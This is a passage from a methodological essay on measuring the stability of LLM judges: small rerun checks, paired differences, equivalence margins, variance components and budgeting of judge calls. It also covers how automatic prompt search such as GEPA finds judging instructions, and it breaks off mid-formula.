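A mean does not show changes that cancel out, and a ranking changes only when two systems swap places. Zhang and colleagues used both in their check on quotations. They averaged three samples per item at temperature 0.7 and then averaged over the items, so sampling noise was unlikely to change the result.

The systems in the check were also fairly easy to rank. On the paper's own benchmark, the new system scored 4.16 overall, while the two older systems in the check, QUILL and QuoteR, scored 3.62 and 3.54. The check left out the closest competitor in the main results, a version that uses GPT to choose among the candidate quotations, which scored 4.12. The judge's noise or the wording of its instructions would be most likely to change which system ranks first when the new system is compared with this version.

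Zhang and colleagues report that the check preserved the order of their system, then QUILL, then QuoteR, but it is unclear which scores they mean. In the main results, QuoteR beats QUILL on novelty on all three test sets, so the order presumably refers to how well the quotations fit, or to some average. The judge's scores are only secondary evidence in this paper, though, since its primary measures of retrieval quality come from human labels.

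Liu and colleagues publish the scores from every rerun, which makes it possible to see what an unchanged ranking can hide. These are the relevance scores on V* Bench, in percent:

| Setting | DeepEyes | Pixel-Reasoner | New model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Main evaluation | 50.0 | 26.2 | 61.3 |
| GPT-4o, temperature 0.2 | 56.5 | 35.5 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4o, temperature 0.5 | 55.9 | 35.0 | 68.6 |
| GPT-4o, alternative instructions | 57.6 | 38.3 | 71.2 |
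| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.5 | 25.1 | 61.3 |
| Human annotators | 53.6 | 37.2 | 69.6 |

The new model comes first in every row, which supports the paper's main claim. But GPT-4o's scores are 6 to 12 points higher in all three reruns than in the main evaluation, and temperature probably doesn't explain the difference. Liu and colleagues report using a temperature of 0 for their evaluations. Going by the percentages, the number of "yes" verdicts rose from 250 to 293 out of 544 between temperatures 0 and 0.2, then fell to 290 at 0.5. The judge answers with a single word, so a small rise in temperature should change its verdicts only on close items, some to "yes" and others to "no".

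More likely, something else differed between the main evaluation and the reruns, such as the version of GPT-4o or the number of votes per item (the main evaluation took the majority of five). Repeating the original setting alongside the others would have tested this. Without that repeat, it is unclear how much of Pixel-Reasoner's 12-point rise under the alternative instructions came from the wording.

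The reruns are also closer to the human annotations. The paper notes that GPT-4o was stricter than the annotators on relevance, and it advises caution about absolute scores and the gaps between systems. The sufficiency results justify this caution, since DeepEyes led Pixel-Reasoner by 18.4 points in the main evaluation but by only 8.0 under the alternative instructions, though the order of the systems did not change.

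### Overlapping intervals do not show stability

Another way to argue for stability is to compute a confidence interval for the score under each setting and show that the intervals overlap. Liu and colleagues don't argue this way, but their figures show how it can mislead. Pixel-Reasoner's relevance score rose from 48 out of 183 in the main evaluation to 70 out of 183 under the alternative instructions. The usual 95% intervals are about 20% to 33% and 31% to 45%. Because they overlap, the score would count as stable despite this increase.

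The argument would fail even if the two scores came from separate sets of items. The standard errors are 3.25 and 3.59 points, so the standard error of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, is about 4.8 points. The observed difference of 12 points is therefore 2.5 standard errors from zero. The two intervals overlap until the scores are about 13.4 points apart, but a difference of 9.5 points is already statistically significant.

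Here both scores also come from the same items, which makes the overlap even less informative. Each interval is wide mostly because another sample of questions might have been easier or harder. That uncertainty is common to both settings and largely cancels out when we subtract one score from the other. What remains depends on the items whose verdict changed. If $b$ verdicts out of $n$ changed from "no" to "yes" and $c$ changed from "yes" to "no", the standard error of the difference is

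$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The paper doesn't give $b$ or $c$, but it gives enough information to calculate that $b-c$ is 22. If $b$ were 26 and $c$ were 4, the standard error would be 2.9 points and the difference would be more than four standard errors from zero.

Even a large overlap between confidence intervals doesn't show that two instructions are equally strict. Suppose a judge grades the same 200 answers under two instructions, passing 100 under the first and 90 under the second. The 95% confidence intervals, 43% to 57% and 38% to 52%, share most of their length. But if the only changes were ten answers that went from pass to fail, the second instruction is almost certainly stricter. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, all ten would go the same way only once in 512 times.

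An evaluator should therefore compute one interval for the difference between settings on the same items. Even if that interval includes zero, it may also include differences large enough to matter. It supports a claim of stability only if all of it lies within a margin the evaluator considers harmless, such as the 0.02 that Bellibatlu and colleagues chose for JudgeSense.

### Why authors keep the checks small

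The main reason is the amount of computation required. The sycophancy check took 450 calls, but running three temperatures, three wordings and five repeats on a benchmark of 5,000 items would take 225,000 calls. Feng and colleagues made 46,080 calls per judge to study just 40 items thoroughly. Long items require even more computation. Some items in *MIRAGE-Bench* reach 10,000 tokens, so one more run over 160 items of that length would add 1.6 million input tokens.

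Authors also have limited reason to spend more when the judge is only a tool in their paper. Some probably add a check because a reviewer asks for one. The appendix by Hu and colleagues begins its robustness test with "Thanks for the insightful question", which reads like a reply to a reviewer. When a paper compares systems whose scores are far apart, or relies mainly on evidence from people, a small check may be a sensible use of money. Thirty items are enough to show that a new wording makes the judge reverse the scale or refuse most requests, but detecting much smaller effects takes more items.

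The cost of judge calls explains the small number of items better than it explains the choice of statistic. Hu and colleagues already had two scores for every reply in their check, so they could have reported the average change, the number of scores that rose and fell, and the number of training pairs that would have crossed the threshold without calling the judge again. Repeating the original instruction does require extra calls, but an author with a fixed budget can make room for them by testing fewer temperatures. The 450 calls in the sycophancy check would also have been enough to score 112 replies four times each, twice under the original instruction and twice under a reworded one.

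## What a check on a small subset can and cannot show

Researchers who rerun a judge on 30 items will notice if a new setting makes it refuse most requests. They can miss a setting that changes one verdict in twenty, because a random sample of 30 items has about a 21% chance of including none of the changed verdicts.

### What 30 unchanged verdicts rule out

Suppose an evaluator rewords the judging instruction, reruns the judge on 30 randomly chosen items and gets the same verdict on all of them. If the rewording changes a share $r$ of the verdicts in the full set, the chance of such a result is

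$$(1-r)^{30}$$

If a check of 30 randomly chosen items finds no changed verdicts, the true rate of change may still be as high as 9.5% (the one-sided 95% bound), because at that rate the chance of seeing no changes is 5%. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, a 9.5% rate would mean 95 changed verdicts. Dividing 3 by the number of items checked gives nearly the same bound, so 100 unchanged verdicts rule out rates above about 3%, and 300 rule out rates above about 1%.

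If some verdicts change, the evaluator will want to know how much the pass rate has moved. When a share $p_d$ of verdicts on $n$ items changes, with roughly as many going from pass to fail as from fail to pass, the standard error of the difference in pass rate is about $\sqrt{p_d/n}$. The table assumes that 10% of verdicts change.

| Items | Verdicts that change | 95% margin of error, in points | Shift detectable 80% of the time, in points |
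|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 5 | ±8.8 | 12.5 |
| 200 | 20 | ±4.4 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | ±2.0 | 2.8 |
| 4,000 | 400 | ±1.0 | 1.4 |

The last column is 2.8 standard errors, the usual threshold for an adequately powered test. On 50 items this is 12.5 points, but the score would shift by only 10 points if all five changed verdicts went the same way. Even that would be weak evidence, because five random changes all go the same way one time in 16.

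### Borderline items are easy to miss

These calculations treat all items alike, but most changes happen on items where the judge has only a weak preference. If 5% of the items are borderline, a random sample of 30 contains none of them 21% of the time. On average it contains one or two, too few to show how the judge treats them.

In the safety data from *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, the three judges agreed on most of the 141 AILuminate responses, and Messing traces the disagreement to a borderline 6%. If that 6% is eight responses, a random sample of 30 would miss all of them about 14% of the time. An evaluator who drew such a sample would probably conclude that wording, temperature and even the choice of judge hardly matter.

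### Yagubyan's ten-question wording test

Yagubyan's wording test covered ten of the study's 29 questions, one from each category. Yagubyan called each of the two judges 20 times per question under each of two instructions, for 800 calls in all. One instruction began "You are an impartial judge", and the other began "Please act as a fair and unbiased evaluator" and added step-by-step directions. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict changed on two questions and GPT-4.1-mini's on three. From these 5 changes in 20 judge-question pairs, Yagubyan concludes that equivalent wordings change the majority outcome 25% of the time.

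If the 20 results were independent, the exact 95% interval would run from about 9% to 49%. They are not independent, because both judges compared the same ten pairs of answers, and a pair that is close for one judge is often close for the other. If the two judges' majorities always changed together, the test would have only ten independent results, and two changes in ten would give an interval from about 3% to 56%.

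Some of the five changes may also come from random variation between calls. A judge that prefers answer A 55% of the time under both instructions will produce opposite majorities in two sets of 20 calls 29% of the time. Yagubyan could have measured this effect without more calls, because he had already run the first instruction 50 times on every question in the main experiment, enough for two separate sets of 20. In that experiment, the majority of 20 calls matched the majority of all 50 about 97% of the time, so random variation probably explains one or two of the changes but not all five.

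Noise has a larger effect on another of the test's figures, the average change in flip rate between the two instructions. The flip rate is the share of calls that differ from the most common verdict, and it changed by an average of 13.4 percentage points. This average ignores whether the rate rose or fell, so random variation alone makes it positive. If a question's true flip rate is 20% under both instructions, the rates measured from two sets of 20 calls will still differ by about 10 points on average.

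The test is reasonable evidence that a new instruction can change the majority on close pairs. It gives only a rough idea of how often that happens. The rate is probably lower on an ordinary benchmark, because Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality.

### Why more items cannot replace more instructions

With 1,000 questions and the same 25% rate, the interval would narrow to about 22% to 28%, but it would still apply only to these two instructions. Suppose one in five reasonable wordings causes a large shift in a judge's verdicts. An evaluator who tries one alternative will miss the problem 80% of the time, however many items the check includes. The chance of missing it falls to 33% with five alternatives and 11% with ten.

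Two instructions also give almost no information about how much scores vary across wordings in general. If the effects of wording are normally distributed, the 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from 0.45 to 32 times the value estimated from two instructions. With five instructions, it runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, and with ten, from 0.7 to 1.8 times.

Messing treats this as a general problem of measurement error. The method first estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, and then predicts the error of any proposed design. Researchers in educational testing developed this two-step approach decades ago under the name generalizability theory. For one judge at one temperature, leaving out the terms for temperature, the variance of the average score is

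$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{wording}}^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{item}\times\text{wording}}^2}{NV} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{call}}^2}{NVR}$$

where $N$ is the number of items, $V$ the number of instructions and $R$ the number of calls for each combination of the two. The item-by-wording term covers wordings that affect some items differently from others. More items reduce every term except $\sigma_{\text{wording}}^2/V$, which only more instructions can reduce.

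An ordinary confidence interval omits that term. In one of Messing's simulations, 95% intervals based on the items alone contained the true average 42% of the time with the fewest items and 7% with the most. Using three instructions raised the figure to about 55%, and adding three judges raised it to about 85%. The simulation used variances rescaled for illustration, so the percentages would differ in other settings.

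### Settings that matter only in combination

Many checks change the wording while the temperature stays fixed, then change the temperature with the original wording. That leaves one combination untested. Suppose 64.5% of items pass under every setting, and another 10% are borderline. At temperature 1, the judge passes a borderline item with probability 0.55 under the original instruction and 0.45 under the alternative. At temperature 0, it passes all of them under the original instruction and none under the alternative. The pass rates are then:

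| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original instruction | 70.0% | 74.5% |
| Alternative instruction | 69.0% | 64.5% |

Compared with the original instruction at temperature 1, rewording alone lowers the pass rate by 1 point, and reducing the temperature to 0 alone raises it by 4.5 points. If these effects added, making both changes would give a pass rate of 73.5%, but the actual rate is 64.5%. At temperature 0, rewording lowers the pass rate by 10 points.

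Checking whether the effect of instruction wording depends on temperature takes only one more run, with the alternative instruction at temperature 0. This interaction is a difference between two differences, so if their errors are independent, measuring it as precisely as a single difference takes twice as many items.

### When the pilot differs from the full run

The arithmetic so far assumes a random sample from the full set. A pilot made up of the first 30 items, or of one convenient benchmark, can leave out the kind of item that makes scores unstable. For example, a pilot without copyright requests would have made the judge in Zhang's HarmBench test look much more stable. Noise can also differ by category. On AILuminate, the variance that Messing's model left unexplained ranged from 0.001 for specialized advice to 0.033 for sex crimes.

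The 250 relevance items in JudgeSense come from 50 search topics, so 30 items from a few topics provide less information than 30 unrelated ones.

The answer format also matters. Messing had the same three judges assess political ideology both by rating single texts from 1 to 5 and by choosing between two texts. The residual, which includes call noise, made up 9% of the variance for ratings and 31% for pairwise choices. A pilot with ratings would therefore be a poor guide to how many repeats a pairwise evaluation needs.

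A pilot can also run with the wrong settings. Bellibatlu and colleagues discarded a JudgeSense pilot in which they had misconfigured a decoding parameter, which controls how the software picks tokens. Repeat agreement was only 0.864, low enough to hide the entire wording effect they later found. Nothing in the output distinguished the fault from ordinary noise in the judge.

In an invented example, 73 of 100 items always get the same verdict. With the correct settings, the judge is also consistent on the other 27, and a rewording reverses 10 of them, so agreement falls from 100% to 90%. With the faulty settings, its verdicts on those 27 items are coin flips under either wording. Two calls agree on the 73 clear items and on about half of the others, or 86.5%, whether or not the wording changes. The estimated wording effect is therefore zero, and adding more items would make that estimate more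 precise without correcting it.

Bellibatlu and colleagues set their 0.90 cutoff for repeat agreement after this pilot. The cutoff also removes judges that are noisy under the correct settings, so the researchers also report the averages without it. Without the cutoff, the loss on coherence is 0.158 instead of 0.181, and the loss on relevance is 0.039 instead of 0.034.

### Pairing the items and fixing a margin in advance

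Evaluators can make a small check more precise by running both settings on the same items and counting the verdicts that change. If the pass rate is about 70% and they run each setting on a different set of 50 items, the standard error of the difference is 9.2 percentage points. If they run both settings on the same 50 items and 10% of the verdicts change, it is 4.5 points. Without pairing, they would need about four times as many items under each setting to match that precision.

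The usual way to support a claim that a change makes no important difference is an equivalence test. It requires the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie within a harmless margin $m$ on both sides of zero. If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of passing takes about

$$n = (1.645 + 1.282)^2\,\frac{p_d}{m^2} \approx 8.56\,\frac{p_d}{m^2}$$

items. With 10% of verdicts changing, this comes to 343 items for a margin of 5 points, 2,141 for 2 points and 8,564 for 1 point. Halving the margin quadruples the number of items. If the true difference is not zero, the test needs even more.

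Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses a similar formula for compressed language models, but with 0.84 in place of 1.282. An equivalence test can fail on either side, and 0.84 suits a test that can fail on only one, so the chance of passing is 60% rather than the 80% Singh intends. The paper's item counts are therefore about 28% too low.

Singh's results show why the test is worth running. The scores of two compressed versions of one model differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics questions, yet on 17.7% of the questions one version was right and the other wrong. By the formula above, showing that they are equivalent to within 2 points would take about 3,800 questions. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none was based on a numerical margin set beforehand.

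Fixing the margin beforehand matters because anyone who chooses it after seeing the results can pick one that the results satisfy. Bellibatlu and colleagues disclose that they set their 0.02 threshold after the first judge's results were in, and for that reason do not call it preregistered. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates its margins from the data, but uses them only to state how large an effect the data rule out. In one comparison with a sample of 20, the estimated effect was 0.06 standard deviations, but the data ruled out only effects larger than 0.26. When a margin is too wide to be useful, the paper calls the result inconclusive.

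*GENIE* (2026), which proposes a measure of novelty, uses an equivalence test to check whether paraphrasing changes the scores. The test's margin is 0.2 standard deviations of the original scores. Such a margin works on any scale, but it can be too wide. If scores from 1 to 10 have a standard deviation of 2, the margin is 0.4 points, which is more than the average gap between competing answers in Yagubyan's study. A margin based on the decision the scores will inform is easier to defend. For example, if one system leads another by 6 points, a 2-point change in that lead doesn't affect which system is ahead.

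### Oversampling borderline items

An evaluator who knows which items are borderline can include more of them in the check. These items may already be apparent from the main run, for example because repeated calls disagreed or ratings fell close to the pass mark. The evaluator must choose the items before seeing the results of the rerun, and then weight the borderline items and the rest by their shares of the full set.

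Suppose a benchmark has 2,000 items, of which 100 are borderline. A rewording changes 40% of the verdicts on the borderline items and 1% of the rest, so the overall rate is 2.95%. In a check with 30 items from each group, about 12 of the 60 verdicts would change. The raw rate of about 20% is far too high, but weighting corrects it:

$$\hat r = 0.05\,\hat r_{\text{borderline}} + 0.95\,\hat r_{\text{other}}$$

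A random sample of 60 items would give a standard error of 2.2 points. Sampling 30 borderline items and 30 others lowers it to 1.8, and sampling 12 borderline items and 48 others lowers it to 1.5. Half the sample is therefore too large a share for the borderline group if the goal is to estimate the overall rate. The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that each group's best share of the sample is proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation within it. By that rule, borderline items should make up about a fifth of the sample, four times their share of the benchmark.

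The other items still need checking because a new instruction can create problems where the old one had none. Ruling out a rate of change above 1% among them would take about 300 unchanged verdicts.

### Dividing calls among items, instructions and repeats

The variance formula also shows how to spend a fixed number of calls. Suppose a judge rates answers from 1 to 10. The variance is 1 between items, 0.01 between wordings, 0.1 for the interaction of the two, and 0.36 between identical calls. With 600 calls, the standard error of the average score is:

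| Items | Instructions | Calls per combination | Standard error |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 600 | 1 | 1 | 0.112 |
| 200 | 1 | 3 | 0.127 |
| 200 | 3 | 1 | 0.095 |
| 60 | 10 | 1 | 0.136 |
| 600 | 10, each item under only one | 1 | 0.059 |

Repeating each call three times is worse than using three times as many items, because new items average out the call noise just as well and also average out differences between items. Three instructions are better than one, but ten leave too few items. The last design avoids this tradeoff by dividing the items among the instructions. It is the best of the five for estimating an average, but worse for finding which instruction produces different scores, since no two instructions share items.

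Real data lead to similar advice. On AILuminate, Messing predicts that using three instructions and three judges on all 141 items would cut the standard error by 49%, with nine times as many calls as a single instruction and judge. Using five instructions and repeating every call eight times would take 120 times as many calls as the original and cut the error by only another 3%. Averaging reduces random error, but it does not remove a bias that the judges share.

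The best division depends on the variances, which an evaluator can estimate from a pilot. Messing suggests at least 30 items, two instructions and three repeats, or 180 calls, to find the largest source of error. A bigger pilot in the ideology study used 30 of the 150 items with three instructions, three temperatures, three judges and five repeats, or 4,050 calls. Its ranking of the sources of error matched that of the full run of 54,000 calls. Its forecast of the variance of the average score was within 6% of the full result for pairwise choices, but about 25% too low for ratings. The pilot was part of the full data, so a pilot with new calls might do somewhat worse. Thirty items can therefore be enough to plan an evaluation if the pilot also varies the other settings.

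### Putting repeats where the judge is least consistent

Repeats are more useful when each item's score matters. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, try to minimise the largest error in any item's average score. Their rule gives the next call to the item with the largest $\sigma_i^2/n_i$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of repeated scores for item $i$ and $n_i$ is the number of calls it has had. The number of calls each item receives is therefore proportional to its variance.

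For example, three items with variances of 0.04, 0.36 and 1.6 would get 4, 36 and 160 of 200 calls, and each item's average would have a standard error of 0.1. Dividing the calls equally would take 160 per item, or 480 in total, to reach the same standard error on the noisiest item. If the evaluator wants only the average over all three items, each item's calls should instead be proportional to its standard deviation, which gives about 19, 58 and 123.

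Nobody knows the variances beforehand, so the method starts by making the same number of calls for every item. Saha and colleagues tested it on 1,000 answers, each with 30 stored ratings from a judge, and simulated new calls by drawing from those ratings. They report that the method needs about half as many calls as dividing calls equally for the same worst error. Their results roughly support this. With 50,000 calls, the method had a lower error than equal division did with 100,000 in four of eight tests, and an error 6% to 22% higher in the other four.

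Most evaluations cannot achieve this saving, because the starting phase alone used about 20 calls per answer. The saving also depends on a tuning parameter that the researchers chose because it worked well in these same experiments. With a less suitable value, the advantage over dividing calls equally had almost disappeared by 50,000 calls. Yagubyan suggests a simpler approach of making 5 to 10 calls on every item and then 20 to 50 on the ambiguous ones.

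*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the approach to several judges with different prices and noise levels, so that an evaluator can use a cheap judge on the items where it is reliable. Both methods distribute calls for instructions the evaluator has already chosen. To find out how much the scores depend on wording, the evaluator has to set aside part of the budget for other instructions.

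## Why the best judging instruction is hard to find

Instead of measuring how much wording matters, an evaluator may want to find the best instruction and use only that. But no instruction is best in general. The evaluator first has to choose an objective (such as agreement with human labels), a judge model with its other settings, a task and a set of items. The *globally optimal* instruction is then the one with the highest expected value of the objective:

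$$p^* = \arg\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[u(J_p(x),\,y)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of possible instructions and $D$ is the population of items for the task, each with material $x$ and a human label $y$. $J_p(x)$ is the judge's verdict under instruction $p$, and $u$ scores that verdict, for example 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. Changing the objective, the judge or the items can change which instruction is best.

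An instruction is *locally optimal* if no small edit improves it. It may still be far from the global optimum, because two changes can help together even if each one hurts alone. Suppose a judge's accuracy depends on two choices:

| | Scale of 1 to 5 | Scale of 1 to 100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| No examples | 80% | 78% |
| Five examples | 78% | 84% |

With the 1-to-5 scale and no examples, accuracy is 80%. Changing only the scale or only adding examples lowers it to 78%, so an evaluator who tries one change at a time keeps the original instruction. Making both changes would have raised accuracy to 84%.

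### Too many instructions to try

Ten choices with five options each give $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, instructions, before counting different phrasings of the same choices. *HPSS* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2025) varied eight features on which earlier judging instructions differed, such as the rating scale, the number of example ratings and the order of the parts, which gave 12,960 combinations. Its search tried 71 of them, which cost about $8 with GPT-4o-mini judging one quality on one dataset. At that rate, trying all 12,960 would cost about $1,500, and trying 9.8 million about $1.1 million.

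A search can skip most of the possible instructions if similar ones perform similarly, but they don't always. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic search to find irrelevant additions that would make a model fail. Adding a few sentences of trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an instruction for solving competition mathematics problems lowered GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 76% to 10%. This was mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of an answer. The search selected these sentences for the damage they did, so a random edit would rarely be as harmful.

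*SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly performance changes as instructions become less similar. The researchers converted each instruction into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the distance between two instructions with the difference in their accuracy. Accuracy stayed correlated over about four times as much distance on a financial labeling task as on two other tasks, which involved financial formulas and operating apps. Small changes to an instruction are therefore a better guide for the search on the labeling task. All the instructions came from the researchers' own searches, so the results apply only to the kinds of instructions those searches tried. None of the three tasks involved judging.

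### Why the winner's score is too high

Evaluators can only estimate an instruction's accuracy from a limited number of labeled items, so the instruction with the highest score has usually been lucky as well as good. If $K$ instructions all have a true accuracy of $p$, the best score on $n$ items exceeds $p$ by about

$$\kappa_K\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution (1.87 for 20 draws) and $\rho$ is the correlation between the instructions' errors. With 20 instructions, a true accuracy of 75% and 100 items, the winner would score about 83% if the errors were independent. Errors are usually correlated, because all the instructions face the same easy and hard items. At a correlation of 0.8, the winner would score about 79%, but it would still be no better than the other 19.

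Selection is worthwhile if the instructions really differ, but the winner's lead is still exaggerated. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, separate the error that all candidates share from the error specific to each one. If the true accuracies have a standard deviation of $s$ and the separate errors one of $e$, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

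$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

In the example with a correlation of 0.8, $e$ is 1.9 points. If $s$ is 2 points, the winning instruction appears to be 5.2 points better than the average of the 20 instructions, but is really about 2.7 points better. The truly best instruction would be 3.7 points above the average. The evaluator therefore gets most of the available improvement, but should not report the winning instruction's measured score as its true accuracy.

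Hu and Tang also measured the problem by having Qwen models repeatedly rewrite the instruction for classification and mathematics tasks, keeping a rewrite only if it scored higher on a fixed set of items. The first rewrite often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were real improvements. When the set had 16 items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on them than on 600 other items. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

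Earlier studies had found similar problems. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) reports that choosing a prompt from a few examples has about a 27% chance of lowering accuracy by about 13% compared with an average prompt. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), accuracy was often 5% to 20% higher on the items used to search for prompts than on test items.

The remedy is to score the chosen instruction on labeled items that were not used to choose it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns against using the same labels to choose a prompt and to report its performance. The separate set also has to be large enough to give a precise estimate. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 64 new items removed the average bias from the reported gain, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

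### Labels that disagree and criteria that change

The human labels that define the objective also contain errors. If a share $\epsilon$ of yes-or-no labels is wrong at random, a judge with true accuracy $a$ has a measured accuracy of

$$\epsilon + (1-2\epsilon)\,a$$

With 10% of labels wrong at random, two instructions with true accuracies of 85% and 90% score 78% and 82%. The order is still right, but the smaller gap is harder to detect. Errors that follow a pattern are worse because they can change the order. If the graders tended to favor long answers, an instruction that led the judge to do the same could score higher than a more accurate one.

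People disagree more on some tasks than others. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, human raters agreed more on sentiment (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86) than on toxicity (0.68). Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Averaging 10 or 15 ratings per sentence, as the study did, reduces random disagreement but doesn't determine which interpretation of "toxic" the judge should use.

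Graders can also change their minds about what they want. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool that generates judging instructions and code checks, then selects the ones that best match the user's own grades. Most participants graded how well a model extracted the names of people, organizations and other entities from tweets. Five participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and five reinterpreted existing criteria. For instance, two participants first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

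People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria partly by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. One participant in their study twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not consider bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A search for the best judging instruction that treats such grades as fixed labels may find one that fits criteria the grader has already abandoned. The study was small and didn't measure how much drift changes the choice of instruction, but it gives evaluators a good reason to look at varied outputs and revise their criteria before starting a search.

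The same written criterion can also mean different things to different people. Two participants wanted no hashtags in the output. For a tweet with "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave out the company and the other wanted it to return "Nike" without the symbol, so a single instruction cannot satisfy both.

### When accuracy, consistency and severity conflict

Even when the labels are settled, the best instruction depends on how the evaluator weighs different goals. The longest instruction in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* led to about 81 fewer wrong passes than the shortest, but about 150 more wrong fails. If both errors are equally bad, the shortest instruction is better. If a wrong pass is more than about 1.9 times as bad as a wrong fail (150 divided by 81), the longest is better. A safety team might therefore choose the longest instruction, while a team that wants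 to avoid rejecting good answers might choose the shortest.

The instruction that gives the most consistent scores can also differ from the one whose scores best match human ratings. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* reports that asking for step-by-step reasoning gave the most similar average scores across languages, while giving the judge a role, such as an expert evaluator in the relevant language, gave the highest average correlation with human ratings, 0.483. An evaluator who wants both has to weigh them against each other, or set a minimum for one and maximize the other.

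### A different judge, task or language

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* tested nine prompting strategies with four open-weight judges on four tasks in 27 languages, collecting more than a million scores. Translating the judging instruction into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points on a five-point scale but lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32 points overall and by 2.16 points for texts in Yoruba.

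Part of this contrast may come from the baseline, because Gemma's scores were unusually low under the plain English instruction and several other strategies also raised them. Most of the texts were human-written references, so a higher average does not show that a judge became better at telling good texts from bad ones. Native speakers checked the translated instructions for only some of the languages, so poor translations could explain some of the changes.

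Human ratings provide stronger evidence that the best strategy depends on the judge. On about 12,600 machine translations involving African languages, instructions in the text's own language gave Gemma its highest correlation with the ratings, 0.455, and gave Aya its lowest, 0.219. Aya reached 0.404 when it was assigned a role. An evaluator who tuned the instruction on Gemma and then switched to Aya would have been using Aya's worst strategy.

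The ranking of the strategies by average score also differed between judges. For translations in widely used languages, the average rank correlation between two judges was 0.46. It was 0.04 for languages with little training data, and −0.30 for summaries in widely used languages. Many scores were close to the maximum, so some of these rankings depend on tiny differences. Even so, there is little support for recommending one strategy for every judge and language.

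Wen and colleagues also found that an instruction's effect depends on the judge. Including ten example ratings in the instruction helped GPT-4o-mini on average and hurt Qwen2.5-14B, although both effects varied greatly between tasks. However, a good instruction can keep part of its benefit on new data. Wen and colleagues applied eight of the strategies they had found for Qwen to another dataset that measured the same or a similar quality, such as coherence. The average correlation with human ratings was 0.46 with the original instruction, 0.54 with the transferred strategy and 0.58 with one found on the new dataset, so transfer kept about two thirds of the gain.

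### How automatic prompt search works

Programs can try instructions faster than people can. Most follow the same basic loop: propose a new instruction, score it, keep it if it does well, and revise again. GEPA, the method by Agrawal and colleagues, works as follows when an evaluator applies it to a judge:

1. The evaluator supplies a starting instruction and labeled items. The program reserves some items for feedback and others for selection.
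2. It picks an instruction from its pool and runs the judge on a small batch of feedback items.
3. A language model reads the judge's reasoning, the scores and any written feedback, then rewrites the instruction.
4. The program runs the new instruction on the same small batch and discards it if the score does not improve.
5. If the score improves, the program tests the instruction on all the selection items and adds it to the pool.
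6. When the budget runs out, it returns the instruction with the highest average score on the selection items.

For example, suppose a judge passes an answer that cites a nonexistent study, but a human labeled it "fail" with the comment "invented source". Under the rewritten instruction, the judge might have to treat citations it cannot confirm as errors. That could correct this verdict but make the judge fail good answers with obscure sources, so the program also needs the wider test in step 5.

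A program that always revises the instruction with the best average can get stuck. Suppose there are ten items, and instruction A gives the right verdict on items 1 to 7, B on items 6 to 10, and C on items 1 to 3. A has the highest average, but B correctly judges three items that A gets wrong. GEPA keeps every instruction that achieves the best score on at least one item, then drops those that another instruction matches or beats on every item. It drops C because A does at least as well on every item. It then chooses between A and B in proportion to the number of items on which each has the best score, so A has a 7 in 12 chance of being revised next and B has a 5 in 12 chance.

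On four tasks with the model Qwen3 8B, this rule raised average test performance by 12.4 points over the starting instruction, while always revising the best instruction raised it by 6.1. The tasks were answering questions, following instructions, checking claims and protecting private information, rather than judging.

GEPA still compares only the instructions it has tried, so it can't rule out a better one, and a different search can find a different instruction. Agrawal and colleagues also tested a version that merges parts of successful candidates. On average, it did better than the ordinary search with GPT-4.1 Mini but worse with Qwen3 8B. On the instruction-following test IFBench, Qwen scored 36.9% with the starting instruction, 38.6% after the ordinary search and 28.2% after the search with merging. That last search had returned the candidate that did best on its selection items, but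 the candidate did worse than the starting instruction on new items.

Much of the benefit of automatic prompt optimization may come from trying many candidates. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) reports a test in which checking five rewrites on validation items before accepting one worked significantly better than accepting rewrites without a check. Checking only one rewrite was not significantly better than skipping the check.

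### Why more items can make candidates look alike

A search also needs instructions whose true scores differ enough to detect. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, split the variance between the observed scores of $N$ instructions into noise and real differences. With $K$ items and $M$ calls per item, it is approximately

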